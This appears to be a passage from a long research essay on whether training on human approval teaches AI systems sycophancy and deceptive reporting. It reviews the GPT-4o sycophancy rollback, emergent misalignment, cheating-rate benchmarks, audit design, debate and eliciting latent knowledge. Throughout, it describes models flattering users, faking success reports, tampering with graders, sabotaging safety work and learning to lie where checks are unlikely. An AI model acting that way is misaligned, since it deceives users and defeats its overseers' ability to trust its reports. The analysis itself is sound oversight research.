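On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of truth or good judgement. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

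The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' feedback had probably added to the sycophancy.

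Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank correction 0.2 higher than a flattering answer, while users' thumbs score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the thumbs carry a share $w$ of the total weight, flattery gets the higher reward when

$$0.3\,w > 0.2\,(1-w), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w > 0.4$$

If the share starts at 30% and developers separately test two changes that each add six percentage points, training still favours the correction in both tests. Together, the changes raise the share to 42%, and training then favours flattery.

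OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial couldn't have caught the problem reliably because it measured approval, as the new training signal did, while the expert testers applied a different standard.

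This is good evidence that raters' systematic errors can get into a widely used product through a signal that is right most of the time. We can infer little from it about the model's aims, since a habit of agreeing would explain everything OpenAI described. OpenAI also didn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. It is mildly reassuring that OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but people noticed the flattery quickly because it was so crude, and they would take much longer to notice a plausible falsehood.

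In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After the model was trained with RLHF, people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems, although the model had become no better at either task. The raters might have caught more errors with an hour for each answer, but raters in ordinary training are often hurried too.

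### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief. The starting model sometimes agrees with it and sometimes corrects it. Under ideal training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the odds of agreement increase by the factor

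$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\,]}$$

where $r$ is the reward and each average covers the starting model's answers of that kind. If the factor is below 1, agreement becomes rarer.

When $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to its starting model, the factor depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. When $\beta$ is small, a few very high rewards can outweigh everything else. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers get 0 and the most charming 10% get 3. Corrections then have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, training has these effects:

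| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Factor for the odds of agreement | Share of answers that agree afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 17% |
| 1 | 1.07 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 58% |

A developer who tested light training would see sycophancy fall, and might wrongly expect more of the same training to reduce it further. Training is much safer when the starting model strongly favors the correct answer whatever the user believes, because there are then almost no sycophantic answers to amplify.

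The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Which answer gets the higher reward depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices, so strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters favour agreement by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten, and correction by 99% to 1% in the tenth. The average log-odds in favour of agreement are $0.9 \times 0.20 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about −0.28, so the reward model favours correction on average, although raters preferred agreement in most pairs.

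Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and either added a user's wrong suggestion or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from larger samples made the chosen answer more sycophantic on the prompts where reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest.

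This result supports both sides in part, since stronger optimisation helped on most prompts and did harm on the rest. One weakness of the measurement is that the researchers instructed a model to write the agreeing answers, which may differ from those a model would give unprompted. The formula also assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, since that person probably believes any mistake the prompt contains. They didn't test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts. The conjecture would explain why adding those ratings made sycophancy worse than paid raters' judgements had.

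They also derived a correction, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the last row of the table, subtracting 0.86 would hold agreement at 20%. They proved that the corrected policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more than the starting model does. But to apply the correction, developers need to know which beliefs are false and which answers agree with them, even if only by implication, and the ratings contain neither piece of information.

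### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training with graders that check results can also produce bad habits. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four small environments, each with a loophole that nobody told the models about. Models often found the loopholes and learned to act safely only in situations that looked like tests, to claim that wrong answers were right, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to edit a score field they could access. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only performance would have missed the change. In several cases, the habits were harder to remove when a model had learned them by reinforcement than when it had learned them by imitating another model's outputs.

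Whether such a habit spreads beyond the setting where it formed matters more for the dispute than the habit itself. In 2025 researchers found several cases in which training a model in one narrow kind of bad conduct made its conduct worse in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Models that had learned to write insecure code, for instance, could also deceive people and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reviews these findings.

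Learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught models facts about ways to cheat graders, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. An Anthropic study from August 2026 again found that learned cheating led to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

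One explanation is that a pretrained model can play many characters, because it has read text by and about many kinds of people, and that later training selects among them. A character who hides security holes in other people's code is probably dishonest elsewhere too, so rewarding insecure code would strengthen the whole character. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that an instruction used during training could reduce the spread of misbehavior, and related work shows that models that misbehave under instruction in training are less likely to misbehave later without the instruction. This fits the explanation well, because doing a bad thing on request is much weaker evidence of bad character than doing it unasked.

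If this is right, small errors in ratings could do more damage than their share of the training suggests. Lying gets the software agent a higher rating on only 5% of its tasks, but those lies might strengthen a generally dishonest character. Doomimir could welcome this argument, but a habit of claiming success may not spread the way a habit of planting security holes does. In the four small environments, learned shortcuts transferred to other tasks, but in what the paper calls "structured but limited ways".

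### Good conduct as 5% of the training

Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether the effect also works in the other direction. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about what could go wrong. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. In one, a user is about to publish an article on turmeric and can't find a medical study the assistant cited earlier. In another, a manager wants to push a risky software update to 620 warehouse robots so that their lights look brighter for a visitor.

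The researchers trained one model on OpenAI's ordinary mixture of reinforcement tasks. They trained another with the same amount of computation, but replaced 5% of the mixture with the new conversations. They compared the two on 53 separately designed evaluations of deception, cheating, safety, medical advice and other topics. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

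A stricter test used only conversations about health for the 5%. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a big change to come from conversations about medicine, though the model still cheated a lot. Training that left out health and science also improved medical answers.

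The grader of these traits matters as much as the person who gives a thumbs-up. Each conversation came with written criteria. In the turmeric case, a good answer had to retract the claim clearly and avoid invented citations. The paper's main text doesn't identify the grader, but it was probably a language model, since that is the usual way to mark so many long answers. Such a grader can easily detect whether an answer retracts a claim, but it may miss that the evidence offered instead is also false. If it rewards every answer that sounds careful, it makes much the same systematic error as a rater who rewards every answer that sounds confident.

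Another model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. So the conversations alone didn't produce the effect. The result also weakens the hope that models will learn good conduct from any broadly sensible reward, such as one for helpfulness.

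The researchers also tested more mundane explanations. The trait-trained model refused more requests, 24% against 13% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chat. But when they compared only cases where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It might also have become better at recognising tests. It did better on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real users' conversations, where recognising tests would help less, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Part of the larger gain on the other evaluations may therefore reflect behaviour that appears mainly in tests, although the two sets of evaluations also measured somewhat different things.

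### Whether the good conduct lasts

Users and developers can also push a model towards bad behaviour after training. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally when told to be a careful adviser, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply stopped following instructions.

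They also trained models to give bad medical advice and recorded how much each score changed. For this comparison, they used a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with the traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
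| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The earlier training protected the rest of the model's conduct much better than its medical advice, the only conduct that the harmful training directly opposed. As in the maze experiments, this gives Tyre's hope little support, because the model fairly easily lost the good conduct that later training penalised. It is also unclear how much the traits contributed, since Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have made the model equally resistant.

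### A general notion of good conduct

Some researchers explain both the good and the bad results by proposing that models hold a fairly general notion of good conduct, which a small training signal can strengthen or weaken everywhere at once. Suppose a model cuts corners 30% of the time in both medicine and programming, and training on medicine divides the odds of cutting corners there by five. The rate in medicine then falls to about 8%. The rate in programming also falls to about 8% if one general disposition controls both fields, but stays at 30% if each field has its own habit. The results of the health-only experiment fit a shared disposition better.

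Studies of models' internal activity give this some support. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite researchers who found patterns of activity that correspond to toxic characters. Strengthening these patterns made models misbehave on many kinds of task. Other researchers found that training on bad advice suppressed patterns associated with a helpful assistant, and that reactivating them restored better behaviour. These results are roughly what we would expect from Davis's argument about pretraining, because people already write about honesty in medicine and honesty in programming as related.

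The optimists' case would be much stronger if developers could get a model's general disposition right with trustworthy judgements in a few areas, because they wouldn't then have to rate every situation correctly.

But the general disposition seems to explain only part of what models do. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between scores on different alignment evaluations was 0.107, which is low but more than chance would produce. One common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, against the 15–21% expected by chance. Much of the remaining variation must come from abilities or habits specific to each test. Newer models are also better at many things, which could create some correlation without any shared notion of goodness.

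Sceptics can also accept that training has changed something general in a model but deny that the model now cares about what is good. Rewards for careful medical answers might teach a model that its graders care about honesty and safety, and a model that seeks reward would then behave better on programming tests too. So would a model that had learned a general notion of *what people call good conduct*, which may be more likely to be learned from text than a notion of what is actually good. The two notions agree about invented citations and faked test results. They differ where people are predictably wrong, and the evaluations contain few such cases because somebody had to write down the right behaviour to score it.

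Højmark and colleagues' method could help separate these explanations. If the trait-trained model stayed honest even after learning that its grader rewards finishing a task by any means, that would be much better evidence of a good motive than a higher score on fifty more evaluations.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

Some of the newest models hardly ever cheat in tests designed to catch it. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had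 to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
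| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's account of the results, and the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure comes from Faisal's. Each rate is an average over scenarios, so it can hide cheating concentrated in a few of them. An agent that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%.

The wide range counts against the idea that modern training inevitably produces an agent that cheats whenever it can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of cybersecurity skills and similarly concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape how much a model cheats, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But all five models in those tests cheated, and when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less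 than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the language model it used to detect cheating can miss cases.

One would expect a cheating rate of 0.8% from an agent that wants to do the job properly, but also from one that wants a high score and can tell that these evaluators punish cheating, since most of the scenarios offer a fairly recognisable temptation. The low rate does rule out an agent that takes every shortcut it sees. A very capable agent may also have less need to cheat, because it can finish more of the tasks honestly.

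Tests that vary the circumstances are more informative. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under different instructions. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. When the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. It may have fallen partly because some models hadn't realised what the rules were, but the threat of failure would also deter a model that cares only about passing. Cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, much as Tyre feared an agent would turn to the nearest method that nobody had penalised. Four models cheated more under instructions meant to prevent cheating.

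Agents that behave well alone may also cheat after seeing a teammate do it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, letting agents see their teammates' work. Some rarely cheated alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. When the agents moved to a new problem where they couldn't see teammates' work, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

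Neither side's account fully explains how these agents behaved. Agents with a settled aim of doing honest work should have stayed honest after seeing another agent cheat. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which a careful reward-seeker would have avoided. Imitation probably explains much of this behaviour. A low cheating rate measured on single agents is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a team, where one early cheat can change what the others do.

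## What could supply the missing signal of goodness

Tests for cheating work where somebody has written down the right behaviour and can check for it. Nobody can check on a tenth of the software agent's tasks, and when one of those repairs fails, a false report gets 0.6 more approval than an honest one. For training on approval to produce an agent that cares about working software, developers need some judgement that doesn't share this mistake. They might get it by checking a sample of cases properly, relying on a few labels they trust, showing raters more of what happened, or stopping the system from influencing its own ratings.

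### Checking some of the work

Auditing alone has to catch two thirds of the false reports before honesty pays, but a penalty lowers that share. If the rater tests a random share $p$ of the repairs that used to go unchecked and scores every false report this exposes $-c$, a false report earns $0.9(1-p) - cp$ on average, against 0.3 for an honest admission. Honesty pays when

$$p > \frac{0.6}{0.9+c}$$

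If the rater gave 0.8 for an honest admission, the 0.6 would become 0.1.

| Score for an exposed lie | Checks needed if admitting failure earns 0.3 | Checks needed if it earns 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 11% |
| −2 | 21% | 3.4% |
| −5 | 10% | 1.7% |

Rewarding honesty more does about as much as a severe penalty for cheating, and it may work where a penalty alone doesn't. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models an agent that can't solve 30% of its tasks. After developers start to penalise cheating, the agent learns to work honestly on the solvable tasks, but to cheat and conceal it on the unsolvable ones. It learns to admit that it can't do a task only if the reward for admitting it is high enough.

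Too much reward for the honest answer causes a different problem, in which the model reports faults that aren't there. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked language models whether short Python functions were correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input on which the function failed, which a program could test. No test could confirm "correct", so that answer always earned a fixed amount $b$, even when the model was bluffing about a buggy function. A working counterexample earned $r$. If a share $v$ of the model's counterexamples work before training, they earn $vr$ on average, so honesty should survive training when $vr > b$. With $v = 0.7$, a working counterexample must earn more than about 1.43 times as much as the unchecked answer. No run that met this condition ended with the model bluffing nearly everywhere, either on code or on similar tasks in logic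 and school mathematics. But when $vr$ was three times $b$, both code models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

The software agent could go wrong in the same way. If success earns 0.9 and admitting failure earns 0.8, a repair isn't worth attempting when the effort outweighs the extra 0.1. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies incentives for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown, and assumes that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. Developers can therefore test a claim of success by running the program, but they have no simple test for a claim that a repair was impossible.

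The check also has to cover the behavior it is meant to teach. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of a task that required an agent to deliver audio clips by a permitted route and report accurately on the delivery. In both runs, a tool rejected the agent's attempt. The agent admitted the error in one run and claimed to have delivered the clips in the other, but both runs earned full reward because the grading program checked only the final state. Grading more runs this way wouldn't have taught the agent to report honestly.

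Several weak checks can replace one strong check if their errors are independent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proves that if $K$ independent checks each expose a share $s$ of false claims, and exposure always makes a lie unprofitable, at most $(1-s)^K$ of claims can be profitably false. With three checks that each expose half of false claims, this limit is 12.5%. But three raters who read the same polished report may all miss the same half, which raises the limit to 50%. Everitt and colleagues' majority vote fails against shared mistakes for the same reason.

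### Making a few checks count

Developers also have to decide how to combine a few verified results with many unverified ratings. The obvious method, replacing the rating with the verified score wherever there is one, can still reward false reports when few are checked. If the rater checks 5% of the agent's false reports and scores them 0, while the rest score 0.9, a false report still averages $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$, far more than an honest one.

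A standard correction gives each verified case extra weight, to stand for all the cases that nobody verified. With a share $q$ of cases checked at random, the training score for a checked case is

$$A + \frac{G - A}{q}$$

where $A$ is the rating and $G$ the verified score. A false report that escapes the check gets 0.9, and one that doesn't gets $0.9 - 0.9/0.05 = -17.1$. The average is $0.95 \times 0.9 - 0.05 \times 17.1 = 0$, which is what a false report is worth.

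*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model did arithmetic with a suggested answer in view. Always copying the suggestion would have given an accuracy of about 30%. Training on a flawed proxy alone raised the proxy score to 0.959, but true accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32% because the model learned to copy. Replacing the proxy score with a verified score in 5% of cases still left accuracy at 32%, and doing so in 20% of cases left it at 45%. With correct weighting, verifying 5% of cases was enough to prevent the collapse. Average accuracy during training was then between 90% and 95%, depending on the method, compared with 97% when every case was verified. The best method also used 4,096 verified labels to set up its reward model, so it relied on more verified data than the 5% suggests.

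Rare checks with large penalties can make training erratic, though. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against a proxy reward model and audited some of its answers with more trusted reward models. An audit replaced the proxy's score with the trusted one and added a fine if the proxy's score was much too high. The researchers made the fine smaller when audits were more frequent, so that the audit rate times the fine stayed constant. Separate AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% when 2% of answers were audited with large fines, and 71.4% when 20% were audited with small fines. The researchers attribute part of the difference to noise, because a rare large fine lets a few answers dominate an update. A penalty of 5 might therefore reduce the need for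 checks less in practice than the table suggests.

### When the system can tell which cases are checked

An agent that weighs the risk of a check can do so separately for each repair, so a sufficient average rate isn't enough. Suppose the rater checks 20% of the repairs. If the agent has no idea which ones, a penalty of just over 2.1 makes honesty pay. But suppose 90% of the checked repairs look like standard test projects, and only 10% of the unchecked ones do. For a repair that doesn't look like a test, the chance of a check is

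$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 2.7\%$$

and the penalty would have to exceed 21. With a penalty of 3, the agent learns to be honest about repairs that look like tests and to lie about the rest. The rater's checks then find lies about 10% of the failed repairs, although the agent lies about 74% of them.

The problem is worse if the agent can find out in advance which repairs the rater will check. Suppose finding out lowers its payoff by $k$ per failed repair. If it then lies only about failed repairs that won't be checked, it gains $0.6(1-p) - k$ compared with always being honest. At $k = 0.06$, this gain stays positive until the rater checks 90% of repairs. The size of the penalty doesn't matter, because the agent never lies about a repair that will be checked.

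Gans and Holden derive a more general limit of this kind in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026). In their model, rare random checks can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn before acting whether a check is coming, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. If an agent can erase the evidence easily enough, no combination of checking rate and penalty deters every type. Developers then have to make misconduct less rewarding, for instance by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder. Stricter checks also lead the agents that still misbehave to hide it better, so finding fewer violations doesn't prove that fewer occurred.

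According to Gans and Holden, in July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader made no such check.

Developers can make checks harder to predict by drawing them from real work and by choosing which reports to check only after the agent has filed them. But people seldom check at random. They look harder at whatever surprises them, and *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) shows that this habit alone can make flattery advantageous. Suppose users check 40% of the answers that surprise them and 5% of those that confirm what they already think. If false answers are advantageous only when users check less than 21% of the time, a model benefits from a false answer that confirms the user's view but not from one that surprises them, even though nobody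 rewards agreement directly.

Rules for targeting suspicious answers have a similar weakness. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues audited an answer whenever two reward models' scores for it differed by more than a set threshold. Answers became slightly more common just below that threshold, with an excess of 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The uncertainty range for the difference includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the model was learning where the threshold was.

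Tests can catch some misconduct even in current models that recognise them. For *AutoHoney*, researchers at Google DeepMind gave models conflicting goals and planted opportunities to misbehave in four real codebases. Recognising a test usually reduced misconduct, but some models misbehaved anyway. The experiment doesn't show what would happen after long training with predictable checks, because such training would reward models for learning to predict them.

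### A small set of trusted labels

Another option is to collect fewer but much better judgements. Instead of 10 million hurried ratings, developers might collect 10,000 that several people had checked without time pressure. They would train a reward model on those and hope it judged everything else by the same standard.

Leo Gao, who led the 2022 study of overoptimisation, divides this task into two problems. In the first, people have correct labels only for some easy cases, and the model must generalise from them to hard ones. In the second, people also have labels for hard cases, but some labels are wrong and nobody knows which. Ordinary human ratings present the second problem because they are less reliable on hard questions. Gao thinks most of the difficulty lies in the first problem, because careful labelling helps little unless people know how a network tends to generalise.

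The software agent's rater, for example, can already label 90% of the tasks correctly. On those tasks, the rater is satisfied exactly when the repair works, so another million such labels wouldn't help the model distinguish satisfying the rater from making a working repair. The useful labels come from cases where a hurried rater would have been wrong and a careful one was right. If hurried raters go wrong on 5% of cases, a random set of 10,000 careful labels contains about 500 of these. A set made up of easy cases may contain none. Even those 500 labels wouldn't help the model distinguish the truth from what a careful rater would say, because the two match in every one of those cases.

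Burns and colleagues at OpenAI built an experiment around this difficulty in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small language model as a stand-in for fallible people and trained a much larger model on its labels. They then measured how much of the distance between the small model and the large model's full ability this training had recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy after weak training} - \text{weak accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak accuracy}}$$

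If the small model gets 60% right and the large one would get 90% with correct labels, a large model that gets 75% after learning from the small one has recovered half of the gap. A large model that only copied the small one would get 60% and recover none of it.

The large models usually did better than their teachers. Burns and colleagues added a training term that encouraged the large model to keep its own confident answer when it disagreed with the label. On standard language tasks, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between the two models was largest. Ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about 10% on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

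The experiment supports the hope that a pretrained model already has the right concept and that flawed labels are enough to get the model to use it. But a small model's mistakes may be harder for a large model to predict than human mistakes, which are common in the text large models learn from. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this difference, which matters here because Wentworth argues that raters' mistakes become easier to learn as models improve.

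Later work has tried to do without the flawed labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues searched for sets of answers that a model found logically consistent and easy to predict from one another, then trained the model on them. On several benchmarks, including checks of mathematical solutions and common misconceptions, this did as well as training on correct labels. But the method can only bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues tested similar methods, and methods that extend labels from easy cases to hard ones, on less convenient data, including some with a feature more prominent than truth. None worked reliably. What people would say about something is probably also a very prominent feature to a language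 model.

Careful labels are expensive. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) examines how to spend a fixed budget, which might buy 10,000 labels at ten cents each or 100 at ten dollars each. The best choice was many cheap labels, a few good ones or a mixture, depending on the budget and the prices. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at the same cost, because it drew on what the model already knew about the task. A mixture seems sensible for training on human approval too, with cheap ratings for most of the learning and careful labels where cheap ratings are predictably wrong, though someone must first identify those cases.

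OpenAI trained a model on beneficial traits and found that training on health also improved its behavior in programming. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that a small signal of goodness could be enough.

### Raters who see more

A rater who judges advice before anyone has followed it must predict the consequences, and the system can influence that prediction. Waiting to see the consequences avoids this problem. For example, if a customer uses the repaired program for a week and 80% of failed repairs show up in that time, the check passes the 67% threshold without any penalty for lying. But waiting slows training, and the check still misses faults that take years to appear.

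*RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) simulated the consequences instead. In one setting, a chatbot advised customers about products, and ordinary feedback taught it to make them optimistic about features the products didn't have. When evaluators saw a simulated outcome before giving their rating, the trained chatbot served customers considerably better. At least in theory, the method works even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world. But that requires the AI to simulate what it really expects, and an agent that wanted a high rating would have a reason to simulate something more pleasant.

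A rater can also get help from a second AI that has a reason to object. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, down to a sixth level with a million claims. Nobody could read them all, but the opponent can pick the weakest claim at each level, so the judge follows only six claims and checks only the last. This favours the truth only if defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

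Debate between models sometimes helps judges find the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the debaters could quote from but the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, the results were mixed when compared with a judge answering alone.

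A dishonest debater can also build an argument so large that neither side can locate the flaw in it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a version of debate in which one model breaks the argument into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that the honest side can win without much more computation than its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. It is unknown whether arguments about real software or policy meet that condition. Debate also doesn't change the judge's values and tastes, so a judge who likes a confident tone will still like it in a debater.

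### Asking the system what it knows

The most ambitious proposal is to get the system to tell raters whatever it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), usually shortened to ELK. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may know of the theft from its other sensors, so people train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions. They train it on cases where they already know the answers.

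Two reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates what the AI knows into an answer and reports the theft. The other works out what a person watching the screen would believe and reports that the diamond is safe. Collecting more cases that people can judge doesn't distinguish the two, a difficulty Christiano had already described with his stock-buying AI. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the translator and described a possible failure for each.

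*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), following earlier work by Evans and colleagues, distinguishes truthful systems, which make true statements, from honest ones, which state only what they believe. The goal of ELK is honesty, but developers can't observe beliefs directly, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that no reward based only on behaviour can directly pick out the answers a system believes.

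Rewarding true answers can still encourage honesty indirectly, because an agent that wants the reward does best to give the answer it thinks is most likely to be true. The paper's example is a football referee who trusts the linesmen and always follows them, and whose decisions are therefore honest even when the linesmen are wrong. Random mistakes in the reward don't remove this incentive as long as right answers still earn more on average, but predictable mistakes do. For example, if a system is 90% sure that a statement is false but knows that 70% of labellers believe it, the system earns more by calling the statement true.

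Bottman and Oblomkov have some evidence that a system can keep knowledge after it stops reporting it. In one of their logic tasks, training made a model claim that conclusions followed when they didn't. A simple readout of its internal activity, fitted before that training, could still tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. This is a good sign for ELK in a small setting. But the researchers could fit and test the readout on generated logic problems with known answers. Where nobody knows the answers, a readout that tracks human belief could look just as good as one that tracks the truth.

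Checking a model for consistency is a partial test that doesn't require known answers. *Position* (2026) suggests rewording a question in misleading ways and comparing the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities. This would catch a model whose stated confidence follows the user's opinion, but would miss a reporter that always described the same mistaken human belief.

If ELK succeeded completely, though, raters could learn everything the system knew about the cases they judged, including whether a repair had worked. They would be close to the omniscient raters that Tyre asked about in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, and Wentworth's answer, "roughly speaking, yes", would largely apply to them. Training would no longer reward the system for exploiting its raters' ignorance.

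Even all-knowing raters would not teach the system to prefer goodness to high ratings. Their ratings would always match how good something was, so both aims would earn the same reward, and other influences, such as pretraining, would have to determine which one the system learned. Full ELK would also let people ask the system what it expected its plans to do to them, and they could stop it if they disliked the answer.

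### Approval the system cannot influence

A system that can't affect its ratings has less to gain from aiming at them. Ordinary security measures can prevent some of this influence. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes training tasks whose grading runs in a separate, locked-down area. When the developers ran a probe in place of the agent's code, it read 7,011 files and found none of the expected answers. Such precautions protect a grading program much better than they protect a human rater, because the agent influences the rater by doing its job.

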